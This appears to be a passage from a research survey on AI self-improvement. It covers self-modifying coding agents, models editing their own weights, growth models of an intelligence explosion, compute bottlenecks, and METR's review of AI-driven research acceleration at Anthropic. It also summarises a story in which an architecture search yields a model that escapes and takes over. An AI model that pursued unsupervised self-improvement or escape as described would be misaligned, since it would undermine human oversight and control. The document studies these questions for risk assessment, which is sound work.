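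Adoption by other developers is a stricter test, because building a large model around a new layer risks much more compute than a search does. KDA passed this test when Moonshot AI used it in Kimi Linear. The ASI-Arch team has published the code for all 105 of its designs. Liu and colleagues cite that work, but they chose the human-designed GDN2 as a strong starting point for their own search.

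## Systems that modify themselves, and whether their gains compound

In the searches described so far, the language model that proposed the new designs was no better at the end than at the beginning. In a self-improvement loop, the improved system or its successor would run each new round. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines might design an even better designer.

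### The argument for a runaway search

The argument that such a loop would cause a sudden jump in capability has five premises:

1. A design exists that is much better than current ones.
2. A search can propose it.
3. Cheap trials can recognize it.
4. The improved system searches better than its predecessor.
5. The gain arrives faster than outsiders can follow.

One much better design would be enough for a single jump in capability, if a search proposed it and trials that use little compute showed it was better. Compounding matters because even a search that finds only modest gains could add them up to a large one, if each gain makes the next easier to find.

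Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for compounding in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that people have improved their tools and methods for centuries while their brains have stayed much the same, but that an AI that rewrites its own code would also improve the part that makes the improvements. In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from that debate, he reasoned that such a loop would either stall or produce explosive growth, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

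Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations by many people, so a single project is unlikely to find one that puts it far ahead of everyone else. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the idea of a sudden start. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it but already useful, so progress would speed up before the most capable system arrived. Christiano still expected fast change. In his "slow" scenario, world economic output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

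Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) applies the argument to architecture search. A researcher reruns an evolutionary search at a larger scale to satisfy a reviewer, and the search produces a model that escapes and takes over the world. As fiction, the story shows how the premises could fit together but is not evidence that they are true.

The switch from the LSTM to the transformer shows that a new architecture has brought a large gain before. But people designed the transformer, and searches run by agents have so far found gains of less than a factor of two. Small trials can also miss designs that help only at scale. A separate question is whether an improved system is also better at searching for further improvements, and researchers have begun to test this on systems that modify themselves.

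### A coding agent that rewrites its own tools

A coding agent is a language model plus the ordinary code around it, including instructions, tools for editing files and rules for what to do after a failure. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let an agent rewrite this code while the language model stayed fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change on programming tasks instead.

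Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A fixed procedure analyzes the parent's test results and suggests a new feature. The parent then adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
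4. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix problems that users reported in real open-source software. In a separate experiment, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

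To test whether the improved agents were better at making improvements, the researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system did better on both benchmarks, which suggests that some of the changes helped the agents modify themselves.

However, the original agent was a weak starting point. Its editing tool could only view or replace whole files. Anthropic had already given the same version of Claude a simple prompt, a command line and a better editing tool, and it solved 49 percent of the full set of 500 tasks. Anthropic's engineers had tried several ways of editing files and found that string replacement, in which the model specifies the old text and its replacement, was the most reliable. The Darwin Gödel Machine arrived at the same method. Another system built by people,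 OpenHands, had reached 53 percent with the same model in October 2024, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024).

These scores are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 of the 500 tasks. With 200 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even so, the search clearly ended near the level that human engineers had already reached with the same model.

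The weakness of the original tools is even clearer with a stronger model. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 19 percent of the tasks with those tools, and 59.5 percent with the tools that the search had developed for its predecessor. The changes therefore also helped a model they were not made for, but that model already had most of the ability they brought out.

The poor editing tool may also explain the apparent compounding. An agent that has to replace whole files is bad at both solving programming tasks and changing its own code, so fixing that tool helps with both. Such a fix can only be made once, so the experiment shows that an early improvement can make later ones easier, but not that this continues after the agent has decent tools. Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so continuing for much longer would have been difficult.

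Good coding agents may also differ in how useful their descendants are. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

### Rewriting the improvement procedure

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for choosing what to improve, and its agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The underlying language models, the scoring rules and the method of choosing parents stay fixed.

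On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent of tasks in 80 rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine started higher and reached 30.7 percent. An editable improvement procedure therefore had no visible advantage in coding, although it matched one that people had designed specifically for coding.

The gains looked larger on other tasks. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71, but the first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so only about 0.2 of the gain reflects better predictions. A reviewer program designed by people scored 0.63.

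In a robotics task, the agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practiced writing rewards for walking forward, then had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The best agents wrote rewards that made the robot jump. Their median score was 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard reward that measured height.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned a general skill. They gave programs developed on paper review and robotics a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed during this test to measure only the skill it had already acquired. The table shows the median gain after 50 rounds.

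| Parts taken from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence so far that a system can become better at improving other systems. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, and it carried over to a task the agent had not practiced. The programs had added score tracking across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one stored note, generation 55 predicted paper decisions most accurately but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths. A later note records that an overcorrection led the agent to accept 94 percent of papers.

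The difference in the table is also partly due to a format problem, because the untrained grader again produced unusable answers and scored zero. In most runs, the original meta agent could not fix this within 50 rounds. The experiment therefore compares a competent improver with one that often failed at a basic step, so it is little evidence of how much further a competent improver can get.

In a longer test, programs with and without the earlier training modified themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. The trained programs reached 0.64 and the untrained ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier training gave a head start, which should have grown if the gains had compounded strongly, but the untrained programs had nearly caught up by the end.

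The grading task may leave too little room for improvement to show such an effect. In a further experiment, the system started from a human-designed grader and raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Changing the model's own weights

Both of these systems rewrite the code around a language model, but another approach is to change the weights directly, without training. The Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes an experiment that Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators published in November 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with about 800 million parameters.

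Astra changed 131,072 of the small model's weights, or 0.016 percent. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, then rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, according to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). This is one of the smallest changes, by number of weights, to produce such a large gain.

The small model kept repeating parts of its reasoning, and 93 percent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra found a direction in the weights of two layers that was linked to the repetition and adjusted it, which cut that share to 33.1 percent. The share of answers that ended normally therefore rose by 60 points, more than enough to account for the 40-point gain in accuracy. The score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21 to 62.3 percent, as one would expect from fixing a general fault.

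A control experiment supports the explanation that Qwen's large gain came from ability the fault had hidden. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets stuck in loops, and found no significant improvement in mathematics. Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a small edit could remove.

Astra edited a model thousands of times smaller than itself and did not become better at editing, so the experiment was also not a self-improvement loop. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the Hindustan Times that Astra could probably edit the smaller model only because its training included similar earlier experiments by people.

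In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 27B edit itself. The model combines standard attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. In each session, it could read and change its weights, run the edited version on practice problems and compare its answers with the original's. The software blocked all gradient calculations, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning about what it found.

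In one session, the model compared its internal vectors for answers that finished with those for answers that ran out of tokens. It then weakened the average difference between the two, a direction u of length one, in two matrices of layer 8:

W ← W − 0.05 · uuᵀW

If a matrix's output had a component of 2 along that direction, the component is now 1.9. Accuracy on 490 new problems, with eight answers each, rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

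The model achieved a larger gain with a different edit, adding 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. This raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8 percent, far more than chance would explain, and needs no extra computation per answer. In Gated DeltaNet, the time-step bias helps control how quickly the layer's memory fades, so the edit probably makes the model forget earlier text sooner. That could help it stop repeating itself.

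But this edit, too, mainly helps the model finish its answers. In the earlier session's initial diagnosis, 80.5 percent of answers reached the 4,096-token limit, and 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. In one later example, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times and never answered. The edited models ran out of tokens less often. The results do not show that the edits taught the model any new mathematics.

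The gains also did not build on each other. Every editing session started from the original weights, and the original model always made the edits, so the sequence is better described as several independent attempts than as a loop. Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose without ever falling over eight consecutive sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of these, and in the other three it submitted one that replaced the previous edit. Even if an edit's quality had nothing to do with its place in the sequence, three edits would rank in rising order of accuracy one time in six.

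Larger models may be better at modifying themselves. Of three smaller models in the same family, the one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, the 4-billion model made itself worse and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. The smaller models added random noise to their weights, while the largest model measured its own internal vectors first. However, the comparison includes only a few sessions, and the largest model also withdrew its edit when it had the same 16,384-token limit as the others. It succeeded after the researchers cut the limit to 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests.

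Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the largest model by filling eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33 percent, but would have recovered to 55 percent with only the change to the faulty matrix. Although the model found the fault, it was poor at recognizing which parts of its repair were useful, a skill that a compounding loop would need.

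An experiment can test compounding only if the edited model makes the next edit. *Self-WSP* (2026) does this with Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model picks a layer, inspects one or two of that layer's weight matrices and proposes a change. If the system adopts the change, the edited model makes the next decision. Damage can compound too, because an edit that harms the model's reasoning also makes its later edits worse.

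### How fast a compounding loop would grow

A simple growth model shows what would happen if the gains did compound. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it multiplies the value of a given amount of compute, and let R be all the research effort spent on it so far. The model assumes that

S = R^r

where r describes the returns to research. If r is 1.5, doubling the cumulative effort multiplies quality by 2^1.5, or 2.8. If r is 0.7, it multiplies quality by only 1.6. The model also assumes that AI systems do all the research and that their effort is proportional to their quality. In suitable units, this means

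dR/dt = S

Reaching quality S takes a cumulative effort of S^(1/r), so the extra effort needed to double S is also proportional to S^(1/r). The systems supply that effort at a rate proportional to S. The time for a doubling is therefore proportional to S^(1/r − 1), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one unit |
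|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and slows but does not stop if r is below 1. The table also suggests that Yudkowsky's choice between fizzling out and exploding is too stark, because the pace changes only gradually over many doublings when r is close to 1.

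In this model, r above 1 makes progress accelerate, but even at 1.5, quality rises smoothly rather than in a step. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the pace implied by tenfold progress a year, the system takes about 14 months to get one year ahead of the old trend. Quality would double more than seven times in that period, and anyone with regular access would see the pace increase.

Outsiders might still see a sudden jump if they measured progress rarely enough. A developer that kept all its new systems private for those 14 months and then released the latest one would appear to deliver more than two years of progress at once. So the premise that the gain arrives faster than outsiders can follow depends on both the mathematics of the loop and the developer's secrecy and release schedule.

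The start of the loop could also be abrupt. If AI systems took over research and immediately multiplied total research effort by ten, the first doubling would take 11 days instead of 3.6 months. With r at 1.5, progress that would have taken a year at the old pace would take about four weeks. This is still a change of slope, but many outsiders would experience it as a jump. Christiano's objection applies here, because earlier and less capable systems would probably have raised research effort in stages.

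The formula cannot hold forever, because with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 3.6 months, it predicts infinite quality after about a year and a half. Long before that, the software would approach physical or mathematical limits, or some other input to research would run short.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r could well be above 1. They rely on earlier estimates, which compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew and put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. A later analysis by Davidson and Tom Houlden uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If all values in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 58 percent.

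Estimates of r for language models depend on how researchers measure progress. If cumulative research effort doubled every year, the eight-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues would imply an r of 1.5, which means acceleration. Under the same assumption, the annual gain of 1.58 times that Gundlach's team estimates at fixed compute would imply an r of 0.66, which means a slowdown.

The lower figure is more relevant to a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, but it may be too low because it leaves out most improvements in training data and reinforcement learning. Better software can also make each AI researcher more skilled and reduce the compute it needs, so doubling training efficiency might more than double research output.

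The NanoGPT speedrun gives another rough estimate of r. Between months 8 and 24, training became 2.3 times faster. If the contestants worked at a steady rate, their cumulative effort tripled over that period, and 3^r = 2.3 gives an r of about 0.76. But the contestants also used ideas from years of earlier research. Counting that effort would make the relative increase in effort smaller and r larger. The rate of work probably varied too, so the true value of r could be above or below 1.

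Developers may find the easy improvements first, so r could also fall as the loop continues, much as the speedrun's gains shrank. If r started at 1.5 but fell below 1 after five doublings, progress would accelerate and then slow. Davidson and Houlden allow for such limits but still give about a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

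### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no extra chips, most of them would be waiting for results. Economists describe this problem with a formula that combines labor L and compute K. With equal weights, the rate of research is

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is zero or positive, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, fixed compute limits the speedup, however much labor is available. The table shows this limit, with both inputs starting at 1.

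| ρ | Maximum speedup from unlimited labor |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| 0 or higher | No limit |

A limit of 5.7 would allow a year of progress in about nine weeks. That would be a large speedup, but the limit would rule out the explosive growth in the simple model unless developers found ways to get more from their chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how readily labor and compute can replace each other in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that the two could readily replace each other when they used total research compute, but that compute was a severe bottleneck when they allowed for the growing size of the largest models.

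The reversal comes from different assumptions about what counts as a useful experiment. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of the same size. But if its largest model has also grown tenfold and useful experiments must grow with it, the laboratory can run no more useful experiments than before. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to tell with confidence which assumption is right.

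Eth and Davidson reply that better software can relieve the shortage. If an algorithm doubles training efficiency, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones earlier and learn more from small models. Davidson adds that estimates from other industries may not apply, because no factory has had an almost unlimited supply of skilled workers to look for ways around its bottleneck.

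Experience with layer changes partly supports this reply. Compared with Primer's random search, the agent team that designed CFDN reduced the number of trials far more than it reduced compute. Experiments on small models also gave misleading results about several changes, including HybridNorm. The more often this happens, the more full-size experiments a loop will need.

Training time is another obstacle. In the growth model with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the tenth doubling takes only two weeks, but training a leading model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could train for shorter periods or update existing models instead of starting again. Shorter runs would use up some of the efficiency gains. Updates wouldn't, but a new architecture often can't reuse the old model's weights, so updating works least well for the kind of change that architecture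 search produces.

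## What the laboratories' own records show

The company data that Whitfill and Wu used to study compute bottlenecks ended in 2024, before AI agents did much research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to publish figures on the share of their research that AI systems do and how fast their models improve. Most of these figures come from the companies alone. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish.

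### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

The mix of tasks changed during those months, which could account for the whole rise. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones all year. If the share of easy tasks grows from 8 to 65 percent, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 percent, although the agents are no better than before. The success rate could just as easily understate improvement, if staff give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

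Even if the rise is real, a doubled success rate doesn't mean research goes twice as fast, because people also have to check the failed attempts. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one hour. At a success rate of 23 percent, handing the task to an agent wastes 19 minutes on average. At 46 percent, it saves 23 minutes. Researchers could therefore start delegating a lot of work within a few months while the agents improve steadily.

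OpenAI's staff also credited people with the core pretraining ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that they had developed some of the ideas for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Codex, the company's coding agent. So GPT-6 Astra, which set records on both ARC-AGI-3 and the Capabilities Index, is weak evidence for the power of automated search. The statement about GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret, because Codex could have helped to develop an idea either by proposing a new design or by writing the code to test a person's design. Only the proposal would be a discovery by the agent.

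The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028. OpenAI doesn't claim to have automated its research.

### More code and more work led by AI

Anthropic's published measures of AI's role in its research rose much faster than any measure of how quickly its models improve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

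Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Its May 2025 model achieved a speedup of about 3 times, and its April 2026 model achieved 52 times. But, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the size of a speedup depends on how slow the original program was, so a similar gain is unlikely in the well-tuned code that trains a flagship model.

A third measure is an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude leads, under human supervision. It rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a bias in their ratings could affect the whole series.

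Some observers extrapolate from this index. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the company may come close to full automation by the end of the year. Such dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August reaches 50 percent in February 2027, while a line through the same points in log-odds reaches it in October 2026.

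The index also measures who does the work, not how fast models improve. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without speeding up the next model if those projects are the least important. The pace of improvement could also double with people still leading every project, if AI helps them finish sooner. For now, these three measures are evidence of more activity, with no clear sign of a sudden jump or a change in the rate of progress.

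The Chinese developer MiniMax says that its model M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving the software around a coding model, without human help, and raised the score on internal tests by 30 percent. In each round the model studied failures, changed the code, ran the tests and kept or reversed the change. This process resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's and does not change the network's layers. If the final score comes from the same tests the model used to decide which changes to keep, part of the gain is luck.

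### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of any developer's research. Between August 12 and October 29, METR's staff examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try out the unreleased models. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

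METR had reason beforehand to doubt that it would find a large speedup. If research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, a company can speed up markedly only by adding a great deal of some other input.

METR's report gives two estimates of the speedup, which some press accounts combine into one. The first is measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The second is a judgment that also draws on interviews and on evidence METR could not publish. Most of the team believes that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

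### From benchmark scores to a pace

The measured result depends on how the index is built. Epoch AI's method places models and benchmarks on one scale. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If s is 1, a model one unit higher scores 73 percent and a model three units higher scores 95 percent. A computer program then finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

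The pace is the slope of C over time. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees could start using them. It then compared the slopes before and after October 2025.

Unlike compute or training time, this scale has no natural unit. Suppose three models released a year apart score 120, 130 and 150, so the pace seems to double. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the method assumes, the last model might belong at 142. The pace would then have risen by only a fifth, though the order of the models would be the same. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out this uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the error in each model's score,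 so it also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models.

METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the speedup, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25 percent higher than METR measured, the speedup would be a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

AECI also consists mainly of tasks with easily verified answers, where progress may be faster than in open-ended work. METR also lists reasons to think its estimate is too low. Several growth rates rose again recently, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

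### A step at Mythos or a steeper line

If a developer's models had been improving by 10 points a year, a year of faster progress could mean that the trend has changed, or that one unusually good model appeared that year.

| What happens | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace continues | 10 | 20 |
| One step of 10 points, then the old pace | 20 | 30 |
| The pace doubles | 20 | 40 |

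After one year the step and the doubled pace lead to the same score. Only later models can tell them apart.

This is roughly the problem with Anthropic's public models. thezvi writes that someone who looked only at these could make a case for a step at Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, and an unchanged pace otherwise. thezvi was always skeptical of that reading, and the unreleased models now count against it, because they continue along the steeper line. When METR added the newest of them, the estimated speedup rose to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card of its model Haiku 5.5. (A system card is the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks.)

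The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models, whose training ended in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Because they are so close together at the end of a short series, they have a large influence on its slope. If their scores are a little too high, the line after October 2025 is too steep. A lasting change of slope explains the data better, but another year of models could still show that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the results in the months after it were luck.

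Either way, the central estimate of the total gain is below the one-year threshold. If Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in one year, it ended the year 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. METR's interval puts that lead between 0.5 and 1.8 years, a range that extends past the threshold. Anthropic also built up the lead over twelve months and several models, not all at once.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

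METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributes most of the speedup in October 2026 to AI, with a share of about 80 percent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate is subjective and has a wide margin of error. Nobody tested it by having some research teams work without AI for a few months.

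If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speedup, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that pace by another 1.6. AI's share was probably smaller at first. METR believes other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the index began to rise faster.

The interviews contain evidence for both kinds of cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

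In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. METR treats this as very weak evidence.

A 12-fold productivity gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold speedup for the company. Suppose that 55 percent of the time needed to produce a better model used to go into work that AI now does 12 times as fast, and that the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The new total is 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half the old time. Further gains in individual productivity would add little. According to The Indian Express, employees had reported a sixfold gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In this example, going from 6 to 12 times raises the company's speedup only from 1.85 to 2.02.

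The example assumes that nothing shortens the other 45 percent. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and saw no evidence that any of them would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this result because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the result. If METR is right, Anthropic does not yet face the severe compute shortage that some economic models predict.

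### Why Anthropic had reported less than a doubling

Anthropic's statements before METR's report were more cautious. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again found no sustained doubling of its pace. Six weeks later, METR described a pace about twice the old one.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Speedup |
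|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private risk report | Just below 2, possibly more |
| September | System card of Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| November | METR's fit to AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| November | METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

Estimates of just below 2 and 1.9 are practically the same, given errors of this size. However, Anthropic's August statement was only about the effect of AI on its research, while METR's fit to AECI includes every cause of faster progress. If AI accounts for a factor of about 1.6, as METR's central figures imply, AI alone had not doubled the pace even by October. The word "sustained" also matters, because a few fast months can raise the slope without showing that the higher pace will last.

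Part of the disagreement is real, though. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Brinsa adds that the private version described a true figure above 2 as plausible. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

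The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in her reading, the company had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, small choices about data and definitions determine which side it falls on.

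A new model can affect research only after staff start using it, so its effect on the pace of research shows up in later models. In its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development and whether using the finished model would do so. One of the test's five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which is close to the work that architecture search requires.

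### The public index shows less acceleration

Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index uses released models from all developers, and its highest score has risen at a nearly constant pace. It rose from 135.8 with o1-preview in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year in both periods. The comparison depends on the starting point, however. If it starts with the full version of o1, which scored 142.3 in December 2024, the pace before GPT-5 was only 11.5 points a year, and the pace since then has been about 1.4 times as fast, still well below 1.9 times.

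A company can double its pace without the record rising any faster. For example, if the record rises by 15 points in a year and a company goes from five points behind it to level with it, the company has gained 20 points. A developer that was slow before 2025, as METR suspects Anthropic was, would show a particularly large speedup as it caught up. The record also excludes unreleased models, and Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration is visible only when they are included.

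The public index's growth rate rose from about 8 points a year to 14 around 2024. But METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so most of the baseline period falls after that change. If both results are correct, Anthropic's speedup was in addition to the earlier one that accompanied the first reasoning models.

Astra was not a step on this index either. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in late July, and Astra scored 5.4 points more six weeks later. At 14 points a year, that gain equals about 20 weeks of progress. Subtracting the six weeks that passed gives a D of 14 weeks. Errors of a few points in either score are normal for this index, and one could erase that 14-week lead or double it.

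### What unpublished architectures could hide

None of these records connects a gain to a particular layer. METR had access to data that might show such a connection, including Anthropic's history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning and its notes on which staff contributed to which advances. A new layer that increased efficiency tenfold would probably appear as a sudden jump in the pretraining record. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

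Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. This implies that Anthropic knows of specific methods worth copying, but he did not say whether they are new architectures, better training data, new kinds of reinforcement learning or ways of organizing agents.

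A large architectural gain could also fail to show up in the public scores. A developer that found a way to train with a tenth of the compute might build the same model more cheaply, leaving its benchmark results unchanged, or spread the gain over several releases. The smooth public record is good evidence that no developer has put a discovery of this size into one released model and used all of it to raise capability, but it is weaker evidence that no such discovery exists.

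The evidence on who makes the discoveries is somewhat better. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI's staff said much the same about the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra. So as of autumn 2026, people at both companies still supplied the most important ideas, and AI let them test more ideas in the same time.

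Outside tests can't fill this gap, because they measure what a finished model can do, not how its developer built it. They are also becoming less precise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research and found that these skills are getting harder to measure as they improve (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).
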